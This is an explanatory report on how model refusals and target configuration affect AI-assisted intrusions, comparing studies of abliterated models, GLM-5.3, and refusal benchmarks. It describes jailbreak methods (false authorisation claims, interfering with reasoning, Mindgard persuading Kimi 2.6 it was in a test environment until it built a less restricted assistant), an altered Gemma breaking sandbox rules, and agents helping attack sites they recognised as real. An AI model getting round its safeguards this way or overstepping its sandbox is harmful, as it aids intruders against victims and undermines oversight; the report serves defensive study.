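# Model Refusals and Target Configuration in AI-Assisted Intrusion

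## What are refusals and target configuration, and how can their effects be compared?

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's computer systems, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. Large language models, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now help with much of the work, since a good deal of it is reading documentation, writing code and interpreting a machine's output. Developers train these models to decline some of the requests an intruder would make, but versions that decline less are common. Developers offer some of these versions to security professionals, and users make others by altering models they have downloaded.

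How much that matters to a victim depends on the state of the system under attack, which AI developers don't control. A company that leaves an administrator's page open to the internet behind a default password is at risk even from attackers who don't use AI, while one that installs updates promptly, limits what each account can do and watches its network may hold out against a very capable model. The model's willingness to help and the target's configuration therefore both affect whether an AI-assisted intrusion succeeds, and working out how much each contributes takes some care.

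### An intrusion, stage by stage

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The most widely used catalogue, ATT&CK, is kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its 14 "tactics" run from reconnaissance through initial access and lateral movement to exfiltration (getting the data out) and impact. A shorter scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, starts from Lockheed Martin's scheme and analyses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat-intelligence group. Its examples show what attackers wanted from a model at each stage, but not how often the answers helped them.

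A hypothetical firm has a website, a remote-access service for staff who work from home, a few dozen laptops and a file server holding customer records. The attacker begins with reconnaissance. In the Google data, people used models at this stage to research a target's infrastructure and staff, and to read up on publicly reported flaws in particular products. The firm's set-up determines how much there is to find, since every service reachable from the internet is one more thing to look up.

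The attacker next gains initial access through a stolen or guessed password, a deceptive message to an employee, or a flaw in one of the exposed services. A model can write a more convincing message or explain what a published flaw does. The firm's protection depends on whether a password alone is enough to log in or staff also need a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication), whether someone has installed the latest fixes, and whether the service needed to be exposed to the internet at all.

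The attacker now has a foothold, say on an employee's laptop, and wants to keep it. At this stage, models write and correct scripts, and attackers have also used them to understand the security software they hope to evade. The target's configuration determines what the employee's account can install and whether the laptop reports unusual activity.

A single laptop rarely holds the customer records, so the attacker tries to gain higher privileges and move to other machines. Attackers have requested commands for administering the directory service that holds a company's accounts. IT departments use the same commands in their ordinary work. Much of the outcome depends on ordinary details of the firm's setup, such as whether the laptop's user is also an administrator, whether passwords are stored in a shared folder, and whether the network separates laptops from the file server.

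In the last stage of an intrusion, the attacker collects data and moves it out of the network. Models have helped attackers pick sensitive documents out of large stores and automate copying from compromised mail accounts. File server permissions determine how much one stolen account can read, and monitoring determines whether anyone notices the outgoing traffic.

Target configuration means how the attacked system is set up and run, including its exposed services, credentials, permissions, updates, network separation and monitoring. It affects every stage of an intrusion. A model can too, especially since developers began connecting models to agent harnesses, software that lets a model run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. Without a harness, a person has to carry out each of the model's suggestions.

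The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert evidence review published in February, noted that one developer had reported an intrusion in which its model did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. At the time, models still lost track of long sequences and failed to recover from simple errors, and nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That last finding is now out of date, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The break-in is mentioned in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

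The chain has a simple mathematical consequence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. Its overall probability is then the product of the steps' probabilities, each taken on the condition that the step before it worked:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

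Suppose an attack has five steps (the figures are invented). If each works 95.6% of the time, the whole attack works about 80% of the time. If each works 55% of the time, the attack works only about 5% of the time, even though each step is more likely to succeed than fail. The formula also suggests that raising a step's success rate from 95% to 100% makes very little difference to the whole attack, while a model's help with a step that usually stops the attacker can make a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues call such steps bottlenecks and see the main danger of AI as reducing the time and effort they take. Their example is discovering an unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification, because it counts each step as a success or failure and leaves out moves that improve an attacker's odds without being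 necessary.

### Refusals, and the controls around them

A refusal is a model declining a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, describes two steps in this training. The developer first trains the model on sample exchanges, including some in which it declines a request, such as one to write ransomware, and then rewards it for answers that human or AI graders prefer. Some newer training aims for a safe partial answer instead of an outright refusal.

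Safety training changes a model's behaviour, but the Forum says that it leaves the underlying capability as it was, and that further training or adversarial prompting can undo the training. A model that refuses to write an attack program and one that doesn't know how look the same to a person who makes one request, but the difference matters to someone who gets past the refusal. The Forum describes techniques meant to delete the dangerous knowledge itself as largely experimental.

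Hosted safeguards are the controls a developer runs around a model on its own servers. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring of accounts over time, bans and identity checks. They cover only hosted, or closed, models, which people reach through the developer's or a partner's service while the parameters stay private. Parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or alter the model.

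The distinction between refusals and hosted safeguards matters in practice because refusals are in the model's parameters and are downloaded with them, while classifiers and account checks stay on the server and don't apply to a copy someone runs at home. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that the developer of an open model does not by default see how people use it and cannot recall copies already in circulation.

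Refusals and hosted safeguards share one difficulty. Attackers search programs for flaws, and owners should do the same with their own, so a request can read the same from both. The Forum says effective screening often has to consider context, such as who is making the request and what kind of system is the target, but a single message may not include either.

### Four ways a model comes to refuse less

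"Reduced refusals" covers any state in which a model declines fewer cyber requests, whether its developer set it that way, a user altered it, or someone persuaded it to comply. Results from one of these states do not carry over directly to another.

Some developers sell or lend vetted users a version of a model that refuses less, under schemes called trusted access. The developer still hosts the model, knows who the customers are and can cut them off, and most of the other controls remain.

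Evaluators also test models with safeguards switched off. The Forum describes developers testing a model before they apply any safety measures, to find its maximum cyber capability, and again afterwards, to see how well the measures work. An ordinary customer may not be able to get the level of capability found in the first test. Test conditions also matter. Evaluators often use a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks, and the Forum points out that such ranges have no defenders.

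Abliteration means editing an open-weight model's parameters so that it rarely refuses. It may also change other behaviour, although the people who do it tend to present it as removing only the tendency to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared official versions of two model families, Gemma and Qwen, with versions abliterated by a single author, using the same prompt, which asked for bets on whether something would go up. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also justified themselves at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own answers, although these two findings are exploratory. Confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The study did not test hacking and covered only two model families, but its results are a reason to be cautious about attributing the whole difference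 between an abliterated model and its original to refusals.

Finally, someone can persuade an unaltered model that the work is legitimate. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security services, convinced Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that it was operating in a secure test environment. The model then produced material on cyberattacks and weapons. At first it still withheld output that would cause direct harm, but it then devised a way around its remaining limits and created an assistant with fewer restrictions. The exercise took a week. This is Mindgard's own account, and Moonshot had not replied to it. The case illustrates that persuasion can leave a model partway between its usual behaviour and having none of its usual limits. Persuasion changes no parameters, so the next conversation may start with the refusals back in place, and on a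 hosted model the developer's classifiers and account monitoring are still running.

### Faults in the set-up and flaws in the software

A target can be weak because of a configuration fault or a software flaw. A configuration fault is a mistake the owner made and can fix alone, such as a default password, an account with far more rights than it needs, or a database open to the internet. A software flaw is a mistake in the program itself, so an owner who runs the program exactly as the manual recommends can still be exposed, and will usually have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

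A zero-day is a flaw with no fix yet. An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known or already fixed but still unpatched on some systems. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching the systems that need it. An N-day falls between a vendor flaw and a configuration problem, since the vendor made the mistake and the owner has left it in place. This report counts missing updates as part of target configuration because installing them is the owner's job.

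Developers' safety rules draw a similar line. In the Forum's table of danger thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, Meta has one threshold for the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, for example fully patched and using multi-factor authentication. It has another for a model that finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. A model could cross the second threshold without crossing the first, because knowing about a flaw does not get an intruder through a separated network or past an alert administrator. The Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on what "best practice" or "hardened" requires in detail, so a claim that a model beat a hardened target means little unless the testers specify what they hardened.

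### The comparison, with invented numbers

The two influences fit into a two-by-two table. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose an attacker gets usable help from a model 60% of the time when its refusals are on and 100% when they are off. Suppose also that, with such help, the attack succeeds 80% of the time on a weak target and 5% on a hardened one. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that one attempt succeeds.

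| | Weak target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% |
| Refusals off | 1.00 × 0.80 = 80% | 1.00 × 0.05 = 5% |

Removing refusals multiplies the attacker's success rate by 1.67 on both targets, which adds 32 percentage points on the weak target and 2 on the hardened one. The ratio and the difference are both correct, but they give very different impressions of the same table. The difference is usually more useful for estimating how many more firms will suffer a break-in. Hardening the target cuts the success rate by a factor of 16 with refusals on or off, a drop of 45 percentage points with them on and 75 with them off.

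The ratio is the same on both targets only because the example assumes that a model refuses at the same rate whatever the target, which may well be false. Logging in with a default password looks like routine administration, so a model may not refuse to help with it, whereas a request for a working attack on an unfixed flaw is easy to recognize as an attack. If refusals let through 90% of requests in the easy case and 30% in the hard one, removing them multiplies success by 1.11 on the weak target and by 3.33 on the hardened one. The gains become 8 and 3.5 percentage points. Hardening has the larger effect by a wider margin in this version, since it lowers success by 70.5 points with refusals on and 75 with them off. But refusals now reduce success proportionally more on the hardened target.

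Real data for all four cells are scarce. Murray and colleagues built nine detailed attack scenarios with the help of cybersecurity experts. In all of them, the attacker is assumed to have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by circumventing a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, so the estimates belong in the bottom row. They also avoided modelling specific networks, in part because data on particular set-ups are sparse, and used the type of target as a proxy for its level of defence. Their risk totals also depend on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, and how much damage a successful attack does, none of which the table includes.

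The number of attempts can change the comparison considerably. For two independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), the formula Murray and colleagues use for alternative techniques. For n independent attempts with the same chance p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 attempts on the hardened target, the attacker's chance of success rises from 3% to about 78% with refusals and from 5% to about 92% without them. Refusals therefore reduce that chance by less than a sixth over 50 attempts, compared with two-fifths for a single attempt. On the weak target, the chance reaches 96% after five attempts even with refusals on.

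Attempts on one target are rarely independent, though. Suppose the 5% means that one hardened firm in twenty has an opening the model can find and the other nineteen have none. Fifty attempts on a single firm then have at most a 5% chance of success. Under that assumption, the effect of refusals depends on whether they vary by request or by attacker. If each new request has a fresh 60% chance of an answer, fifty tries will almost certainly produce one, and refusals do little more than delay the attacker. If the model consistently refuses the same 40% of attackers, the overall success rate stays at 3%.

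Attempts can also affect one another through the defenders' responses and the attacker's learning. A failed attempt may trigger an alarm, after which the firm closes the hole or the developer bans the account, making later attempts less likely to work. But Murray and colleagues note that an attacker who has found one way to move between machines can use it again, so later steps become more likely to work. Fifty attempts on fifty different firms are closer to independent, but firms that run the same software share its flaws, so one new discovery may give access to many of them at once.

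### Marginal risk

Another weakness of the table is that it assumes attackers give up when a model refuses. They can still turn to search engines, published exploit code, commercial and criminal toolkits, and their own skill. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues centre their analysis of open models on it, and Murray and colleagues use the same term for the gap between a baseline with no useful AI and a scenario where every attacker uses AI fully.

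Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker working without a model succeeds 30% of the time on the weak target and 1% of the time on the hardened one, and continues without the model after a refusal. With refusals on, success is 48% plus 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, on the weak target and 3% plus 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%, on the hardened one. Removing refusals now adds 20 points on the weak target and 1.6 on the hardened one, compared with 32 and 2 before. With refusals off, the model raises success above the unaided rate by 50 points on the weak target and 4 on the hardened one.

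How much risk a hosted model adds by refusing less therefore depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with a world without AI, but if the attacker can download an abliterated open-weight model, the added risk comes only from what the hosted model can do beyond that one, which depends on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. Kapoor and colleagues accept several baselines, provided that analysts state which one they use. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. In early 2024 they applied it to the automated search for software flaws and judged the added risk from open models to be low, partly because attackers already had automated tools and partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users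 had succeeded with open models. They expected that judgement to need revising as models improved, and models have improved greatly since.

The baseline is hard to observe in the real world. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations, but could not determine whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from defenders getting better at detecting them.

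## Does a model become better at intrusion when its refusals are removed?

The hypothetical table in the previous section assumed that removing a model's refusals changes nothing else about it. Experiments can test that assumption only if they measure willingness and skill separately. If a model attempts a share w of requests and succeeds on a share c of those, its overall success rate is w × c, as in that table.

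Suppose a model attempts half of an attacker's requests and succeeds at 40% of those, for an overall success rate of 20%. An edit that removes the refusals and changes nothing else doubles the overall rate to 40%. If the edit also damages the model so that it succeeds at only 15% of the requests, the attacker is worse off than before. The overall rate alone can't show whether a change came from the model's refusals or its ability, so the useful experiments give the same tasks to an original model and an altered copy, and record why each attempt failed.

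### Four pairs of models on the same tasks

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran such a test in May 2026. They paired each of four official models with a copy that outsiders had altered to refuse less. Two of the official models were versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. The other two, a Qwen coding model and Meta's Llama 3.1, were smaller.

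Each model worked inside the same agent harness on 30 security tasks. In six, it had to find a planted flaw in a small piece of code, and in another six, it had to check whether a program could reach the flaw. In the rest, it had to show that a flaw could be triggered, confirm that a fix blocked it, or write a report for the people who would repair it. An automatic check decided whether each run succeeded. The tasks had no company network to cross and no passwords to steal, so they cover only the part of an intrusion that involves finding and understanding a software flaw.

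David and Gervais ran every task five times, for 150 runs per model. They also gave each model 20 ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security, again five times each. The table shows the total successes.

| Model | Security, official (of 150) | Security, altered (of 150) | Ordinary coding, official (of 100) | Ordinary coding, altered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 21 | 0 | 39 |
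| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 16 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two Gemma results look like clear evidence that refusals hold a model back, and they are unlikely to be luck. If the two versions of the 31B model were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about once in 90,000 experiments. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats five runs at one task as independent, but when David and Gervais compared whole tasks, the probabilities were still only 2.4% for the 31B pair and 3.2% for the 26B pair.

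They nevertheless decline to attribute the difference to refusals. They would do so only if four conditions were met: the altered copy does better on the security tasks, the official model refuses or holds back actions more often, the official model falls behind at steps specific to security work, and the altered copy has no comparable lead on ordinary coding.

Gemma meets the first condition. On the second, the 31B records contain no refusals and no cases of the model starting an action and then suppressing it. The official model attempted everything and mostly failed. On the fourth, the altered copies' lead was larger on ordinary coding than on security, and developers don't train models to refuse coding tasks such as fixing a formatting bug.

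A model could hold back without saying so, by deliberately doing a poor job. David and Gervais's results make this explanation less likely, because reassurance should have helped if the model was reluctant. Their prompts told the official 31B model that the work was authorised, defensive and contained, and it succeeded in none of 150 runs. A prompt designed to reduce refusals produced one success.

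A more likely explanation is that the official Gemma models fitted the test poorly. Under an early, strict version of the harness, all 50 of the official 31B model's runs failed because it misused its tools, against one of 50 for the altered copy. A more forgiving harness removed those failures, but the official model still tended to report its findings badly. In one run it read the correct file and then named the wrong function. It also solved none of 100 small coding problems, although Google presents Gemma 4 as a model for coding and agent work, which suggests that the set-up suited it poorly. David and Gervais point out that, besides refusals, altered copies can differ from their originals in compression and message format, so the Gemma gap may be due to those differences as much as to training.

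In their other two pairs, the altered copy succeeded less often than the official model. Qwen's fall from eight successes to three could easily be chance. Llama's fall from five to none is borderline on the same statistical test, at about 6%, but the difference in tool failures is clearer. They ended 124 of the altered copy's 150 runs, against 35 for the official model. The altered Llama often couldn't issue commands in a form the harness accepted, and a model with that problem can't carry out an intrusion on its own, even if it is willing to.

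None of the models, official or altered, completed any task that required showing that a flaw could be triggered or that a fix worked. These are the tasks closest to writing a working attack. Altering a model did not give it a skill that the original lacked.

One difference that matters for security is that the altered 26B Gemma broke the sandbox's rules in 5.3% of its runs, for example by trying to act outside the sandbox or producing reusable attack instructions. The official version never broke them.

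### Fewer refusals and more useful answers

David and Gervais's models rarely had anything to refuse, because the harness presented each task as contained work on local files. Halloran, who works at the US defence and technology contractor Leidos, asked for openly harmful help instead. His April 2026 study, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compares six models before and after "unalignment", his word for undoing safety training. One of his two methods edits the parameters to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal, which is the technique behind abliteration. The other retrains the model on text that includes a small share of harmful examples.

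He measured refusals with StrongREJECT, a set of 323 varied harmful requests. He measured help with cyberattacks using CyberSecEval 3, a Meta benchmark of 1,000 requests drawn from ten categories of the ATT&CK catalogue. Another AI model judged whether each answer would help with the attack. Three of the six models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

| Model | Refusals: original | Refusals: edited | Refusals: retrained | Cyber help: original | Cyber help: edited | Cyber help: retrained |
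|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 38.7% | 24.6% | 67.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 22.4% | 50.8% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 70.6% | 34.8% | 80.5% | 81.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 26.2% | 21.7% | 92.7% | 94.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 59.0% | 82.4% | 82.3% |

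Halloran concludes that lower refusal rates are "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability". For example, retraining the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B cut its refusals by more than half, but its cyber score fell by 20 points.

It is less clear from his own figures whether they are necessary. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the requests in the general set but gave useful answers to 98.1% of the cyber requests. Editing removed nearly all of its general refusals but changed its cyber score by half a point, because that score was already near its maximum. A model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests evidently does little to predict how it treats another set. Requests modelled on ATT&CK often resemble routine administration, which may be why Llama answered them.

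Editing lowered the models' scores on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions by an average of 2.2%, while retraining lowered them by 13.4%. After retraining, Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions dropped from 79.9 to 30.9, and the share of its summaries with factual errors rose from 54.7% to 96.7%. The edited copy scored 80.3 for following instructions and made fewer factual errors than the original.

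Halloran also tried to reverse the edit by training the edited copies further on harmless material. All six then refused more often, but only three became less helpful to an attacker. The other three became more helpful, so here too, more refusals did not reliably mean less help for an attacker.

Halloran's cyber score is limited because a judge only read the model's text, and nobody ran anything. The same official Llama model appears in both studies. It gave Halloran's judge a useful answer 98.1% of the time, but completed only 3.3% of David and Gervais's small sandboxed tasks. For the edited versions, the figures were 98.6% and zero. The studies used different tasks and separately edited copies, so the gaps between these figures don't measure a drop in ability. Still, they make it risky to treat a high score for written advice as evidence that a model can carry out the work, or to assume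 that an edit that doesn't harm a chatbot won't harm an agent.

### A stronger model: GLM-5.3

The models in these two studies have between 4 and 31 billion parameters and were weak at offensive work to begin with. The effect of removing refusals matters more for a model that can already build attacks.

OpenAI tested this in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It assumed that attackers would do more than remove refusals, so it also trained the model on hacking competitions to make it as capable as possible. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI took this as support for releasing gpt-oss. In the terms used above, OpenAI tried to raise c as well as w, and c stayed too low to concern the company. The test is still a good example of how to run a worst-case check,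 but its reassuring result applied only to that model at that time.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, a far more capable open-weight model, in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model and compares it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attack programs from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders.

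ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into complete working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a gap small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did.

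Anthropic also had people work alongside the model. In one session, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 less than an hour of attention over a day. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer that visited a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The researchers were skilled and chose where to point the model, so a novice might not get the same result.

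By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. In an August news report, Baptista and Chen give the company's unverified ExploitBench scores as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's count works out at about 12%, so the two companies clearly didn't run or score the test in the same way. In a timed test, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. So GLM-5.3 is close to what Anthropic had in April and well behind what it had by summer, which fits a US government estimate that the lag is about four months.

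#### What it took to get past the refusals

Anthropic's team sent GLM-5.3 a plainly malicious request, and it refused. When they falsely presented the same kind of work as an authorised security exercise, the model complied 64% of the time. Interfering with its written reasoning raised this to 92%. An abliterated copy took part in every test.

These figures measure only w. A model that agrees to a harmful task may still fail at it, as GLM-5.3 did in seven of eight ExploitBench attempts.

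To complete the comparison, Anthropic's researchers made their own abliterated copy, which avoids some of the doubt about copies of unknown origin. According to *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, the work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost around $4,400. Refusal rates fell from above 90% to 3% and 2% on two sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on StrongREJECT, the set Halloran used. The altered copy performed as well as the original on scientific questions but a few percent worse on some of the cyber tests.

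Abliteration did not make GLM-5.3 better at hacking, but it did make the model use the skill Zhipu had already trained into it on behalf of almost anyone. The price of a few thousand dollars is modest for a criminal group, and probably nobody needs to pay it again, because several developers published altered versions within days of the model's release.

#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Zhipu. Tom's Hardware's sceptical article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company is also planning to sell shares to the public and has been calling for more regulation. A report that a free rival model is dangerous and poorly protected benefits Anthropic commercially. The report's recommendations, including government testing of capable models, would burden Anthropic's competitors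 as well as Anthropic itself.

The findings don't all warrant the same skepticism. The US government's tests and, in part, Zhipu's own marketing support the claim that GLM-5.3 is highly capable. Admitting that a free model nearly matches a restricted product may not help sales either. Anybody with enough computing power can check the claim that the refusals are easy to remove, since the model is public. Tom's Hardware finds that claim unsurprising because altered open-weight models are common.

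The comparison with Claude needs more caution. Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But nobody outside Anthropic can abliterate Claude, so the highest GLM-5.3 figure comes from a method that an outside attacker could not use on Claude. Tom's Hardware also reports that the unaltered GLM-5.3, asked directly, refuses about as often as Anthropic's models do. The difference Anthropic found is therefore mainly in how well refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, and Claude had the company's safeguards in place during the test.

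### When removal releases skill and when it does damage

The two factors from the start of the section give a simple rule. Call the model's skill after the alteration c′, and suppose that the altered copy attempts everything. Its success rate is then c′, against wc before. The attacker gains if c′ is greater than wc, or equivalently if

c′ / c > w

Removing a model's refusals is worthwhile if the fraction of its skill that it keeps is greater than the fraction of requests it originally attempted. For example, an edit that preserves 95% of the skill is worthwhile if the original model attempted fewer than 95% of the requests.

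For GLM-5.3, the rule strongly supports making the edit when the attacker asks openly, since w is then close to zero. When the attacker lies about being authorised, w is 0.64. If the edit reduces the model's skill by 5%, the altered copy then succeeds about one and a half times as often per request as the original. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can ask again, since the unaltered model has a 95% chance of agreeing at least once in three independent tries. Abliteration probably matters most to someone who wants an agent to run for hours without refusing.

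The official 31B Gemma in David and Gervais's test attempted everything, so w was 1. Removing its refusals could then help only if the alteration also made the model more skilful. That would be surprising, and an apparent gain in skill looks more like a difference in packaging. When w is 1, any damage from the alteration is only a loss, and the altered Llama shows what that loss can look like. The same applies to the steps of an intrusion that pass for routine administration, where there may be no refusal to remove.

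The size of the gain, c′ − wc, also depends on how skilled the model already was. Suppose a model refuses nine requests in ten, and an edit removes its refusals without changing its skill. If the model succeeds at 1% of the attacks it attempts, the edit adds 0.9 percentage points to its overall success rate. If it succeeds at 12%, roughly GLM-5.3's rate on ExploitBench, the same edit adds 10.8 points, even though the refusals are equally easy to remove in both cases.

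## Do refusals stop attackers who use hosted models?

Outsiders can't remove the refusals from a hosted model as they can with GLM-5.3, so an intruder who wants help from Claude or ChatGPT has to ask for it. Whether refusals stop the intruder depends largely on whether the model can distinguish them from someone with a good reason to make the same request.

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester looks for servers running outdated software, reads about its flaws, adapts code that exploits one of them, and tries any passwords found along the way on other machines. An intruder does the same things, often with the same tools. But the tester has a contract in which the owner agrees to the test and lists the systems it covers. A model can't see that contract, and if a user pastes one into the conversation, the model can't reliably verify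 it.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that models fall back on how a request looks. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness for programming, refused to attack Wikipedia but went along with a similar request when the address seemed to belong to a test server on the user's own machine. An address is a poor guide to who owns a system, so judging by it leads models to refuse a tester who has built a private copy of a well-known site and to help an attacker whose target looks like a private copy.

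Some requests are easier to judge. Clients don't pay testers to estimate what stolen customer records would sell for, so a model that refuses such requests loses few honest users. But by the time an attacker asks, the break-in has usually happened.

### Four hundred attacks on one weak server

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, March 2026) tested what models do when the prompt describes an attack as authorised. The target server had three deliberate weaknesses: an online shop with a flaw that let visitors query its database directly, a remote login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of credentials. Each model worked inside an agent harness for up to 25 steps.

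The prompt described the job as an authorised security assessment, named the tools to use and listed the phases of the attack. If a model refused at the start, the harness restated the authorisation and let it try again. A later refusal ended the run. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times. Three were hosted, and the fourth, Qwen, was an open-weight model running on his own hardware.

| Model | Took all three services | Took one or two | Took none | Most common reason for falling short |
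|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 8 | Gave up after the first scan (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 8 | 31 | Anthropic's servers ran out of capacity (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 44 | 0 | Ran out of steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 54 | 21 | Declared the job finished too early (52 runs) |

No refusal persisted after the restatement, and Erdem found no genuine refusals in the logs. An earlier draft of his paper had reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but when he rechecked the logs, he found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from overloaded servers. They came back in about half a second, much faster than Claude's real answers. Claude took over all three services in every run that the outage didn't cut short. A harness that counts refusals automatically can easily record a technical failure like this as a safety success.

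Every model's willingness (w in the previous section) was 1. The differences in the table come from skill and persistence, and in Claude's case from the outage.

The study's scope is narrow. Erdem built the server to be easy to break into, and nobody was defending it. The models were old or small by the standards of 2026, and the harness helped them by telling them to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long in one phase. Erdem owned the server, so the claim of authorisation was true and helping was the right response. He ran no comparison without the claim, so it is unclear whether it persuaded models that would otherwise have refused. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 compared an open request with a false claim of authorisation, and the claim made a large difference.

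### Refusals that depend on how the request looks

In a June 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues measured refusals directly by giving eight American models the same harness and a set of web-security tasks involving government, healthcare, power-grid and transport sites. They think an agent should always refuse to attack real systems in those four areas, whatever the user claims.

In the simplest setting, the agent was given a bare demonstration page that the researchers hosted themselves but displayed under a real organisation's address. In a more realistic setting, it was given a real site into which the researchers had inserted a convincing page with a planted flaw. In the last, it worked with unmodified live sites but only had to explore them and plan a security assessment, with no attack allowed. The table gives the share of runs in which each model refused.

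| Model | Demonstration page under a real address | Real site with a planted flaw | Planning only, live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

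Most of the models refused the harmless version and helped with the realistic one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing every time to never refusing. The prompts for the realistic tests included terms like those in a tester's contract. Jones and colleagues found that such wording was very effective at getting models to comply, so it probably accounts for much of the drop in refusals. A model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

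The models mostly went ahead even though they could often recognise a real site. When the researchers showed them the first page they had fetched from a live site and asked what it was, they identified it as real in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. But an agent examined the target, worked out that it was real and then declined in only 18 of the 800 realistic runs.

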